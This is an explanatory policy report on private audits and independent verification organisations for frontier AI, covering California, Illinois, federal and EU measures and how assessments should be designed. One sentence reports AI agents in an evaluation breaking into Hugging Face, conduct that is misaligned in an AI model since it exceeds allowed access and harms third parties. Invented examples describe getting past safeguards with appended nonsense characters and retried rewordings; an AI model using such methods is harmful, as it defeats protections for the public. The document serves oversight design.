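# Private third-party assurance for frontier AI safety: building the market and covering the time before it works

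## What third-party assurance is and why private assessors are proposed

In third-party assurance, an outside organisation checks what a company has claimed or done and reports the result to people who cannot check it themselves. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for consumer products. In AI policy, the term covers checks on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and on the developers that train them. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The outside organisation, which may be a business or a non-profit, is called the assessor. Most of the proposals are meant to address catastrophic risks, such as a model giving a terrorist effective help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

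Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors whom the companies pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons to distrust that arrangement. A developer's staff can miss dangers or persuade each other to dismiss them, and the company that decides whether a model is safe to sell also makes money by selling it. Publishing more would only partly help, because some of the details are trade secrets and others would be useful to attackers, so somebody trustworthy has to see them in private.

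Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release model tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as evidence that outside checks work. The tests found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Both testers are government bodies, so the example supports outside checking in general but doesn't show whether private firms would do it equally well.

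### The four roles in one imagined release

An assurance market needs someone to write the standard, someone to approve the assessors, the assessors, and the developers they assess. The invented case below illustrates these roles. It builds on an example in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic.

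A developer called Larch has trained a new model and wants to release it in the spring. A government agency's existing standard requires high confidence that the model will not help terrorists make biological toxins, even when skilled people try to trick it. A panel of experts at a licensing office has approved several assessors against that standard after reviewing their staff and methods. Larch hires one of them, Tern.

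Larch gives Tern access to the model, its safeguards, the internal test records and the staff who ran the tests. Tern's biologists and engineers then deliberately attack the model, a practice called red teaming. They find that adding a string of apparently meaningless characters to the end of a question gets past the safeguards. Larch fixes the fault. Tern tries again, fails to break through, and sends its report to Larch and the agency.

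The work continues after the release because Larch keeps changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of such changes. The licensing office also has to monitor Tern. It might run its own attacks on a model Tern has passed, and suspend Tern's licence if they succeed.

In practice one organisation often fills two of these roles. For example, a developer that writes the safety rules it is checked against is both builder and standard-setter. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification of AI, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate bodies.

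### Kinds of check and kinds of approval

Suppose Larch has published a safety framework in which it promises to run a bioweapons test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 80. A compliance audit establishes whether Larch kept that promise. If it did, it passes, even if the threshold should have been 40. An adequacy assessment addresses the harder question of whether the threshold and the safeguards reduce the risk enough, regardless of what Larch promised.

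Tern's red teaming is a technical test of a model. It measures what the model did under particular conditions, including the testers' tools and budget, and the result depends heavily on them. A technical test can feed into an audit or an adequacy assessment, but a score alone can't decide the outcome of either. Certification is the statement an assessor may issue at the end that a product, system or company meets a standard, and it is only as reliable as the check behind it.

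The word "audit" can refer to different checks. Brundage and colleagues use it for both checking a developer's claims and judging its practices against outside standards. Fathom contrasts it with the check it wants, calling for "real evaluation, not a transparency audit". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would separate these two checks, requiring a compliance audit of large developers and an adequacy assessment of the very largest.

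Approval of assessors also varies in strength. Accreditation means that an authoritative body has examined an assessor and found it competent and impartial. A licence is government permission to do the work, and where the law requires one, a check by an unlicensed assessor does not count. A registry may be no more than a list. According to CalMatters, California's bill AB 1405 would have the state open, by 1 January 2029, an online registry where AI auditors can sign up. Unless the law also requires a test of competence, being listed shows only that an auditor has registered.

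In US bills and California law, an independent verification organization (IVO) is an assessor that government has licensed or designated. California's designation is closer to accreditation than to a licence, because *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first set out their design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), starting from two weaknesses in the usual approaches. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "no help with bioweapons" into technical requirements before the technology moves on. Governments have therefore tended to pass the job to industry standards bodies, where unelected engineers end up settling questions of value, such as what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm.

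Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the required outcome, either as a number (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Besides auditing, the private regulators may write detailed requirements, collect fines and build monitoring software. Hadfield and Clark see the software as the main benefit. Billions of dollars go into making AI more capable and very little into tools for overseeing it, and they think a market with paying customers would attract investors and engineers.

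Private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency. To keep them from competing by lowering safety, Hadfield and Clark would have government revoke the licence of any regulator that fails to deliver the required outcome. This works only if government can tell when a regulator has failed. It can count crashes for self-driving cars, but catastrophic AI risk has no comparable measure short of waiting for a catastrophe. In their own bioweapons example, Hadfield and Clark rely on a panel of experts to decide what "high confidence" means. The scheme spares officials from writing technical rules, but someone on the government's side still has to be able to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and write that regulation is only as good as the government's capacity and willingness to regulate.

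They also concede that the market may be too small. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there are too few customers to keep several private regulators in business, and frontier AI is close to that. A global market, in which one private regulator holds licences from many countries, would help with scale, but it would require many countries to set up licensing.

### Ball's proposal and Fathom's model legislation

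Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom and at the Mercatus Center, reworked the idea for American law in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In his voluntary scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year. In return, certified developers get a safe harbour from tort suits (civil claims for injury or damage) brought by people harmed by someone else's misuse of their models. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it stays liable for harm from its own use of its models.

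In a voluntary scheme with competing certifiers, developers have an incentive to pick the most lenient one. Ball tries to prevent this with a shared penalty. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission may hesitate to use it when that would expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once.

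The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts how Fathom, which is funded by philanthropy and takes no corporate donations, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of that bill. In Fathom's model, government sets the outcomes and a marketplace of IVOs verifies whether AI products achieve them. The legal benefit is weaker than in Ball's proposal. A product that passes either earns a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning a court assumes the developer met the standard until the other side proves otherwise, or receives a certificate that only counts as evidence.

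The early state bills aimed mainly at ordinary harms. For example, a draft in the Virginia General Assembly would have had IVOs check AI against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, though Virginia has so far enacted only a study. By June 2026 Fathom was arguing that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harm to persons and property, and that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally. This is a significant concession, because competition was the original selling point and the federal bill is about catastrophic risk.

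### The reasons for going private

Advocates mostly point to what government agencies lack. Ball argues that overseeing advanced AI requires using advanced AI, and that agencies are slow to adopt new technology. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Its work has had bipartisan support, yet Congress has underfunded it and its computer systems are outdated. He expects private donors to be more generous. He also thinks developers would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

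Expertise is the most familiar argument for private assessors, but Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes have hired good people, and he does not list recruitment among the problems unique to government. Hadfield and Clark argue instead that even excellent engineers in public jobs would lack the incentives and backing to invent new oversight tools.

The case against agencies is better documented than the case for private assessors, because underfunding at one bureau is on record, while the private bodies that are supposed to do better barely exist. Participants at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 reported weak demand from industry and hesitant venture capital, and Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* concedes that the market "has not yet materialized at scale". The journalist Jacek Krywko writes in *Can independent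 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem that private assessors share with agencies. Another objection is that developers would choose and pay their own assessors, and an older question is whether government should do the checking itself.

### Start-up lag and the coverage gap

Most of these assessors do not exist yet, so any law that relies on them has a start-up lag. The lag runs from the law that creates the assessor's role until approved assessors have properly checked every developer the law covers. The coverage gap is the set of models that developers release or use internally during the lag without a check by an approved assessor.

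A law can take effect long before anyone can be approved under it, so treating its effective date as the end of the lag makes the lag look shorter than it is. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how an assessor applies and what it must show. Even after assessors can be approved, they still have to hire staff, sign contracts, get access and finish their checks. The lag ends only when the last covered developer has been through a real assessment, which means more than signing a contract with an assessor or having its paperwork looked over quickly.

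The coverage gap depends on how often developers release models as well as on the length of the lag. If five developers each release a frontier model every six months, a two-year lag spans 20 releases. If two of the developers get approved assessors after the first year, four of those releases get a proper check and the gap is 16 models, plus any that the companies used only internally. If all five release every three months instead, the gap doubles to 32 over the same lag.

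## What laws and bills require, and from what date

California has passed laws for approving assessors but doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois has ordered annual audits. Both states' measures have fixed dates. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license assessors and require the largest developers to hire them. Its deadlines for hiring assessors all run from events that haven't happened yet, and the most important one runs from the day officials license the first assessor.

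### California's designation scheme

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency, the state body that includes California's technology department, must issue the rules for becoming an IVO by 1 January 2028.

An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. In writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can judge the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider grounds that include false statements in an application, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

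The 2028 deadline applies only to these rules. SB 813 has no deadline for designating the first IVO, so California could meet every date in it and still have no approved assessor. An IVO's first annual report comes no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so the Legislature can't expect one before 2029 unless the agency finishes the rules early.

The scheme is voluntary, but an audit gives a developer a small advantage in court. If someone sues the developer over harm from its model, an assessor's audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide the case.

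### How SB 813 lost its shield and its commission

An earlier AI version of SB 813 offered developers far more than the final law does. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have raised the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else.

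Legislators first replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption in the next version. The only protection left is a clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.

The version that dropped the presumption also moved the job of designating the private bodies, now called IVOs, from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. A later draft set 1 July 2027 as the deadline for creating the commission. Legislators then dropped the commission and gave the rule-writing to the Government Operations Agency, with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

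Legislators reduced the assessors' duties before the law passed. The earlier drafts required an IVO to carry out the risk-mitigation plan it had submitted with its application, and to address in its annual report whether existing safeguards were adequate. The final law requires an annual report on the IVO's own methods, funding and governance. Legislators also rewrote the definition of a covered audit. It had meant a check of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. It now means a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

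California's Secretary of State entered SB 813 among the state's statutes on 9 September 2026, so some August accounts reporting that it failed are out of date. Because the law creates no duty to use IVOs and offers hardly any legal benefit for doing so, demand for them will have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, insurers or other laws.

### California's registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, *AB 1405* (2026), on the same day. The same agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Earlier versions of the bill set both dates at the start of 2027.

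To register, an auditor undergoes no examination but must give its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

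The rules on auditors' conduct are more substantial. An auditor may not evaluate its own work or audit a company in which it has an interest that would impair its independence. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit. Each report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any gaps in its evidence or access, and the auditor must keep its records for ten years. Earlier versions of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

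The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its requirements on reports and independence, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This should make it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market early. Following accounting standards doesn't show that a firm can find dangerous behaviour in a model, but the law also requires each audit team to have the necessary expertise as a group.

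The ban on unregistered work applies only to covered audits. If Larch, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, hires Tern in 2029 to check whether its internal controls satisfy California's frontier AI law, Tern has to register first. Tern probably wouldn't need to register if Larch hired it only to have its biologists test a model's safeguards by attacking the model, and not to assess legal compliance.

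### Illinois starts first

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. California's agency has until the same day to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the state's registry doesn't have to open until a year later. A developer looking for its first Illinois auditor may therefore find no California registry to consult and no designated IVOs to choose from.

The registry may not help Illinois much even in 2029. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with state law, and registrants list the California laws they work under, so a firm that audits only under the Illinois law has no obvious reason to register. AB 1405 also includes a clause to keep it from impeding or delaying audits that other statutes already require when its provisions take effect, and the clause's wording is not limited to California statutes.

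Illinois has taken the simplest approach to the shortage of assessors. It sets a date and relies on the audit requirement to bring auditors into the market, though there may not be enough competent ones by then. The federal bill sets a similar deadline for compliance audits but doesn't require the harder check until there is a licensed assessor to do it.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Three Republicans and three Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. As of early September, the bill's record showed no further action. Its deadlines start only if it becomes law.

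The bill sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

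A company has to pass both money tests to enter a tier. If Larch had spent $12 billion on AI over three years but earned only $2 billion, it would count as large rather than very large. It would need a compliance audit, but no licensed assessor would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

### Compliance audits within a year

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to publish a safety framework, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. Both duties would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later.

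Compliance auditors would not need a licence. The bill requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, and leaves the developer to find an auditor who meets that requirement. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer may insist that the auditor read the records on the premises or take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

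The one-year deadline is for hiring the auditor, and the bill sets no date for completing the first audit. Since the framework is due on the same day, an auditor who started promptly might have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The first audits would probably show more about whether a developer had set up its procedures than whether it followed them when a release was at stake.

### Adequacy assessments with no fixed date

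Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The assessment would cover both released models and those a company uses only internally.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences and would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no deadline for issuing a licence. Developers would have to hire an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever is later.

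Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due on 28 August 2027, and large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. If the first IVO able to take on a client were licensed by the Under Secretary on 1 June 2028, very large developers would have until 1 June 2029 to hire an IVO. An IVO must report at least every six months, so the first adequacy reports might not arrive until about December 2029, 33 months after enactment. Each month's delay in the first licence would push back the IVO hiring deadline and the first reports by a month. If no qualified assessor ever applied, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

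The floating date avoids requiring companies to buy a service that nobody sells, but the first licence starts the clock for every very large developer, even if the licensed IVO has room for only one client. If there were five such developers and no other IVO entered the market within a year, four of them could then face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor. The bill has no waiver for a developer that tries to hire an assessor and cannot find one.

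### Granting and revoking federal licences

An applicant for a federal licence would submit a plan describing its methods and how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check fixes, its subcontractors, and its people's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

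The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has not met its other obligations under the bill.

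When a model that an IVO verified turns out to be unsafe, the IVO keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer did not make that fix. This gives IVOs a good reason to report the weaknesses they find. An IVO can also lose its licence because its methods are obsolete. This ground is unusual and could matter a great deal in AI, where models might change faster than an IVO's tests even if the IVO does everything it promised.

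The bill gives IVOs more direct influence than California does. An IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by renewable orders of up to 90 days each. The Secretary doesn't need an IVO's referral to use these powers, and so could use them before any IVO existed.

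Licensed IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity could attract firms that would otherwise fear ruinous claims, but it would also leave an IVO with little to lose from careless work beyond its licence and reputation.

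### Reports on the market and limits on state law

The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of assessors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, would report on the IVO market one year after enactment and every year after that. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, identify barriers to entry and examine their independence from the AI industry. The first report would come about six months after the licensing rules were due, so there may be few or no licensed IVOs by then.

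The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing measures that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, names three state statutes as targets: New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

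This part of the bill has no transition period. If Congress enacted it in March 2027, it would override the Illinois audit duty ten months before that duty was due to begin, and the federal compliance audit would not have to start until March 2028. California's two auditor laws look safer because they put duties on auditors and a state agency, but courts might still have to decide whether banning unregistered auditors amounts to an obligation on the developers who need them.

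Federal policy was still changing in late 2026. The White House reached an agreement with AI companies in the autumn. On 19 November, Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined a second bipartisan House proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Models below the 10^26 threshold

The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in training, and that threshold now looks too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing than this. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

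Anthropic would probably still fall under the bill, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" implies that there was at least one. But a developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it has to publish a risk report only when it releases one. The bill also defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A leading model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore go on sale without a risk report, and an IVO would have no duty to consider it. A company that never crossed the threshold would not be covered at all, however much it spent.

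These models would stay unchecked even after the start-up lag ended, however many assessors were licensed, because the law does not cover them.

The bill counts the computing a developer spends on the first training run and on later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, so some models would cross the threshold after their initial training. But the definition doesn't mention the computing spent on a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. The section on emergency orders covers this case by extending an order to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. The drafters could have used similar language in the definition of a frontier model.

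Outsiders would also have trouble checking which developers were below the computing threshold. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. The bill requires a registration statement and a risk report, but neither has to include the number of operations, so officials would largely depend on each developer's own count.

The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that capture dangerous models, taking account of advances in algorithms, but grants only the power to raise them. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, since more small companies with harmless models will cross a fixed threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them. If algorithmic advances cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 operations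 in 2026 could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover the newer model.

Other laws and bills avoid some of these problems. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 have no computing threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold. A law could also use measured capabilities as its trigger, but then somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it, and the market lacks testers.

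### Smaller schemes and the European code

Several other measures are experimental or voluntary. Virginia has a study, and Connecticut has gone further with a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs, which could show how approval works in practice at little risk. Other state proposals include New York's S10373 and California's Assure Act, which dates from December 2026. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would have developers engage evaluators within six months, half the time the FRONTIER Act allows for hiring a compliance auditor.

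Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with duties under the AI Act that began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The code has no licensing step for evaluators, so developers choose them themselves.

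The code does not require outside evaluation of a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already proved safe enough. It also exempts a developer that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. That developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it lets a developer release a model in Europe without any outside test and still comply with the code.

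### Dates

| Date | Measure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act (in force) | Duties for general-purpose AI begin; signatories of the code commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 1 January 2027 | California SB 813 (signed) | The law takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | California SB 813 (signed) | Deadline for IVO application rules and criteria; no date for the first designation |
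| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 (state law) | Annual independent audits begin |
| 1 January 2029 | California AB 1405 (signed) | Deadline for the auditor registry; ban on unregistered covered audits begins |
| Enactment + 180 days | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Deadline for IVO licensing rules and minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Enactment + 1 year | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers must have published frameworks and hired compliance auditors; first GAO report on the IVO market |
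| First licence for an IVO with capacity + 1 year | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large developers must have hired a licensed IVO, which then reports at least every six months |

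## Deciding what assessors check and what counts as passing

California officials, and federal ones if the FRONTIER Act passes, will have to judge whether would-be IVOs can do a job that nobody has fully described. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that states and the federal government have yet to settle or harmonise the criteria an IVO would apply. Someone has to write those criteria before officials can test whether an applicant is able to apply them.

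### Compliance or adequacy

A compliance audit is easier to set up because the developer has already set the standard in its own safety framework. Two competent auditors with the same records should usually reach the same result. But a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. An adequacy assessment addresses what the public cares about, which is whether the risk is acceptable, but it needs a risk limit set by somebody other than the developer.

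*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's frontier AI law, adds two useful checks that fall between these two. One is capability replication, in which the assessor repeats the developer's tests to see whether the results were accurate or cherry-picked. The other is red teaming of the safeguards. Both are good candidates for an early standard because an assessor can do them without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

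The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, similarly describes outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate.

### One claim, two results

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, claims that its new model is safe to release because it gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. In its framework, Larch promises, as before, to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a bioweapons test, and now also promises a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. The model scores 62% and the filter blocks exactly 99%.

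The compliance auditor recalculates the score from the raw answers, confirms that Larch tested the version it plans to release, and checks the filter's results. Everything matches the framework, so Larch passes.

Tern, the imaginary assessor, starts its adequacy assessment from the same records. Larch had tested the model without tools. Tern lets the model search scientific papers, as a real attacker would, and the score rises to 84%. Tern then looks at the filter. Each dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, but an attacker can reword the request and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Tern concludes that the safeguards are inadequate, although Larch kept both its promises.

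Tern also recommends that Larch suspend each account after five blocked requests, which would reduce the attacker's chance per account to about 5%. An attacker could open more accounts, so Larch would also have to make it hard to open several.

Larch might object that nobody had told it that 63% was too high or that 5% was low enough. Without an agreed limit, Tern's conclusion is an expert opinion, and another assessor could reasonably pass the same model. Conversely, if Larch had strong safeguards but filed its test results a week late, it could fail the compliance audit but pass the adequacy assessment.

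### Setting the limit

The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This doesn't settle the argument between Larch and Tern, because somebody would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Those figures don't specify how likely the harm has to be.

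A standard could start with narrower limits that an assessor can test. For example, it could require that a skilled team with a given budget and level of access fail to break a safeguard within a set number of hours. Such a limit would only be a proxy for the real risk, and developers would learn to build for the test, but it would at least let assessors compare results.

The standard also has to cover cases where the assessor can't tell whether a company passes. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the assessor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without good reason. That seems the better default for catastrophic risks, provided the developer can appeal quickly.

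### The company or the model

A model makes a convenient unit because an assessor can run the same tests on several models and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want the company as a whole to be the main unit, and they describe four ways in which an accurate check of one model can mislead:

- The company may have riskier models elsewhere, such as internal research versions or versions made for particular customers.
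- A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can change the risk while the underlying model stays the same.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software links many harmless-looking steps into one long task.
- The public product may be well protected while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

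Kalkar and colleagues would instead attach each finding to a defined service, specifying its version, permitted uses and permitted users. They would not let a company apply that finding to its brand or to a whole family of models. A hospital needs to know how a model behaves in its own wards, and a report on the developer's general practices won't show that.

These positions can be combined, since an assessor can examine the whole company and still state exactly which systems each finding covers. But if a law can start with only one unit of assessment, the company is the better choice for catastrophic risk, because a test of the public product would miss theft of weights and dangerous internal use.

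### Once a year or continuously

Annual audits give everyone a date to plan for, and small assessors can manage them. They suit things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but not the model itself. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model may answer the same question differently after an update, under new settings or by chance, so one good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave next month.

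Brundage and colleagues would have assessors review governance once or twice a year, examine major events such as releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for the fastest changes. A certificate would list the conditions it rests on and lapse when they no longer hold. There is no consensus yet on which changes are big enough to require a new check. If every change counts, a certificate may never last a week, but if the developer decides which ones count, it can avoid a new check by calling an update minor.

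Continuous monitoring also takes up the time of assessors, who are scarce. A sensible first standard would probably require an annual company review and a new technical test for each major release, and add continuous monitoring as the tools improve.

### Before release or also for internal use

Checking a model before release lets the developer fix faults before customers encounter them, and the launch date is an obvious trigger for the check. Internal use has no launch date, and an assessor may not know a model exists unless the developer reports it.

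But a model can do damage without going on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brundage and colleagues note that companies also give some internal tools broader permissions than the public product. A standard that covers internal use therefore needs its own triggers, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person approving each step. It also needs a way to find models the developer hasn't mentioned, and the main difficulty there is getting access.

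### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. For example, a compliance audit of Larch at a low level might accept its test logs as genuine, while one at a higher level would repeat some of the tests.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the assessor can query several versions of one system, switch off some of its safety filters, and see a few internal documents. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policy and its paperwork. For most other things, the assessor takes the company's word. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit. They count a review by the non-profit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage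 risk among the first examples.

At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the assessor gets partial access to the internals of key systems, along with training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff in several departments. It repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled, but they can miss secret training runs and skilled fraud.

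At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the assessor has full access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. It tracks computing use closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the assessment. The conclusion is very likely to be right, but it could be wrong if somebody tampered with the monitoring systems or several parties colluded.

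**AAL-4, very high assurance.** The assessor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, inspect the hardware, make surprise visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These checks should detect even a fairly small hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

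| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
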